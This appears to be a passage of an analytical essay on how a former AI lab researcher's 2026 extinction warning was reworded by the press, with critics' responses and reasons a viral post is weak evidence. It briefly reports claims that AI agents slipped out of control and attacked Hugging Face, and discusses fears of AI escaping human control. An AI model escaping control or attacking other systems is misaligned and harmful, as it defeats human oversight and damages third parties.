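Television coverage also changed the warning. In its posted summary of an interview with Coxon, Anderson Cooper's CNN programme said that companies feel "compelled to race toward building a deadly technology" (reproduced in The Daily Wire, 2026). The word "deadly" presents a feared outcome as a known property. In the interview itself, according to Zeteo, Coxon said he is scared of AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not of what the models can do now.

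Coxon's own wording also varied, which partly helped journalists harden the warning. In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he called AI's escape from human control "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act, and saw "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". "Default" sounds likelier than "could", "the next couple of years" is sooner than 2030, and losing control isn't the same event as extinction.

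Simplicity caused none of this. "Some AI builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030" is one word shorter than the main part of Forlini's headline, and it keeps the attribution, the possibility and the deadline.

### What insiders believe, and whether they are right

The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus accepts much of what Coxon reported but still thinks extinction by 2030 is nothing to worry about. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) argues that someone who worked at both companies can testify to what people there think, but that whether those people are right is a separate question. He complains that the media rarely make that distinction.

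There is good evidence that some lab employees hold this belief, but it is less clear how many do. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names, and their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Coxon wrote "the people building AI", which implies that they all agree. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group of lab employees hold similar views but isn't sure they are a majority. Employees who disagreed had less reason to reply to the thread, so counting the replies won't settle the question, but an anonymous survey of staff would.

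The evidence that they are right is much weaker. Staff see models before the public does, which helps them judge how fast AI is improving. Marcus replies that technical skill doesn't make anyone an expert on how the world works or on war, and knowledge of war matters if the fear is a conflict between humans and machines. He says he has never seen anyone from that camp explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing everyone. Coxon's thread doesn't explain it either.

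But Marcus's title denies something Coxon didn't say. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance also expects humanity to survive, and could agree that AI "is not going to" kill everyone by 2030. To justify telling readers not to worry, Marcus needs to show that the chance is tiny, and he can't do that just by pointing out gaps in the other side's argument.

Lambert objects to insiders' forecasts for a different reason. He thinks Coxon was sincere, but that many people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. Being right early about how capable AI would become doesn't make them right about what comes next. He expects AI to speed up AI research much less than they do, because people and organisations remain bottlenecks and the models still have large weaknesses. One of his readers answered that OpenAI's models had already slipped out of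 control and attacked another company, Hugging Face, without any self-improvement. That is a fair reply about control, but a break-in is far less serious than extinction.

Lambert also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He praises Hubinger for writing "kill all humans", which is at least clear. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. The coverage that week supports his complaint. Axios presented Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, presented it as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe. Axios also listed Dario Amodei's 25% alongside the extinction estimates, but according to The Washington Times it also covers severe job disruption and dangerous misuse.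 Nolan called Hubinger's figure close to the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, but the survey figure wasn't for extinction alone.

Sebastian Benthall, who writes about technology and institutions, wants more precision still. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard way of breaking down a risk:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of some hazard, E is the value of what it threatens, and V is how vulnerable the threatened thing is to the hazard. He thinks the September warnings leave all three unclear. His title comes from a phrase of Marks's, and he asks what could be similarly bad to human extinction. "AI" is also unclear as a hazard. If the fear is that AI helps someone design a supervirus, the virus is the direct hazard, and biologists are better placed than AI researchers to say whether such a virus is possible.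 If it is, somebody might eventually make it without AI, so the world needs better public health institutions either way.

The last step is less convincing. If AI brings the virus forward by ten years, people lose ten years to develop vaccines and ways to detect it. But Benthall is right that the warnings lacked a mechanism, and his formula gives writers something to fill in. The missing words needn't be technical. Marks added "(or similarly bad outcomes)", presumably to be accurate, but this made his sentence harder to understand. If he meant that people might survive but permanently lose control, he could have said so.

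The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), and Constantin reported that he had dismissed it as a "doom loop". In Yang Chen's Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, Michael attributes the alarm to a well-written post that drew together fears of data centres and of change. That may explain why the post frightened people, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to be frightened. He also thinks that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government can reduce AI's harms. Michael had a stake in the matter, though that doesn't make him wrong. He had led failed negotiations with Anthropic and was moving the Pentagon's classified AI work to its competitors.

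### What the tests show in this case

Nobody in this episode said that the danger was too complicated to explain, so the tests can't show whether such a claim was an excuse. They can still show whether plain explanations exist and whether insiders had been candid.

Hubinger's reply fits the claim, a number, a time limit and the word "personally" into two short sentences. The Next Web then explained, just as plainly, that he had given a personal estimate rather than a company forecast or a measurement, and that some researchers put the chance at effectively zero. So a plain version with the main qualifiers exists, but nobody tested it on readers. The headlines are a crude substitute for such a test. Each shows how somebody restated the warning, but headline writers choose words to attract clicks and may have understood the original.

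Not all of Coxon's omissions worked in his favour. His opening post mentioned three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic" but left out that only four months of that were at Anthropic, which made him sound better informed about the company he was leaving. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but feared it would cut corners in future. Someone who had read only that neither company was "acting responsibly" might well assume he had witnessed something. Forlini criticised him for offering no proof or specific examples, and on Anthropic he may have had none. His opening post also left out the equity he had given up, although mentioning it would have helped him.

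Amodei's CNN interview on 13 September is a clearer example. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had written the day before that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training". Leaving out this difference suits a chief executive who wants to sound worried and keep building, because viewers who heard only the sentence about agreement could think that Amodei supported a halt.

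We can learn little from the episode about how AI's benefits are described. Anthropic's statement to CBS mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" without a qualifier, but one sentence from a press office doesn't establish a pattern. Coxon was no more careful about AI's powers than about its dangers, predicting systems that can "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight".

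**Private speech.** Coxon's remark about executives bears on this test, but it is second-hand, and he named nobody. He also told TIME that OpenAI's leaky culture made its executives' true views hard to discern, so it is unclear how many of them had confided in him. Amodei had published his 25% a year earlier, so he wasn't hiding a large number. The better evidence is that several employees spoke up within days of Coxon's post. Zeteo lists some of them and asks what took them so long. paddo borrows Zvi Mowshowitz's term for this, a "preference cascade", in which people admit to a belief once they see that others share it. If that is what happened, the employees could have spoken plainly earlier but were waiting to see that others agreed.

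**Changed incentives.** Coxon looks like the researcher in the invented example who spoke plainly after leaving, but the fivefold ratio doesn't apply to him because he has no earlier public wording to compare. The Algorithmic Bridge's *the singularity paradox* reports that he had never spoken publicly about his fears before. Giving up equity makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly without changing jobs, weeks before a share sale that could value their employer at $2 trillion. That counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff can speak plainly only after they leave, though two senior people may have more freedom than most.

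Christiano may eventually provide a better test. He now sits on OpenAI's board, and anyone can compare what he writes about losing control in the next few years with what he wrote before. Anthropic's October filing for investors was vaguer than Hubinger's post, but Hubinger presumably didn't write the filing, so the difference doesn't show one person changing his words.

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he was right to expect the accusation. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". If they were mistaken, the mistake was about motives. The word "personally" hints that the number was a guess, but neither Coxon nor Hubinger warned readers of this or that its deadline differed from Coxon's.

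Axios suggests a deeper misunderstanding, in which the public hears 10% as it would hear a warning from Boeing's head of safety before take-off, whereas researchers may mean that they are very unsure. It is still reasonable for the public to be alarmed, because if Hubinger thinks the chance is above one in ten, that is a safety warning, however unsure he is. But people would be wrong to think he based the figure on anything like crash records.

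### Why one viral post is weak evidence

The success of Coxon's post may owe more to its timing than to its blunt words. It got about 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which had 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about a million. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, so he looks to timing for an explanation. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near them, and AI agents had recently attacked Hugging Face.

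The posts weren't that similar, though. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is a complaint about priorities, and Sharma didn't say in those words what the peril was. Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all. His wording may have made a large difference, but nobody can separate its effect from that of everything else that changed at the time. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. His former colleagues then confirmed what he had written, and paddo considers their confirmation the main reason the thread spread.

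Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A small early advantage can then grow into an enormous one. False warnings can spread this way as easily as true ones, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right.

They are also no evidence that readers noticed "could", or knew that Coxon was describing other people's beliefs.

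People are discussing Coxon's post only because it spread, which also makes it an unusual one to learn from. According to Lambert, earlier warnings got some attention among specialists and then faded. Some of those may have been just as plain as Coxon's. A researcher who wanted to find out whether plain words help would have to include the warnings that failed to spread, rate how plain each warning was before looking at its view count, and compare posts from the same month by people with similar audiences.
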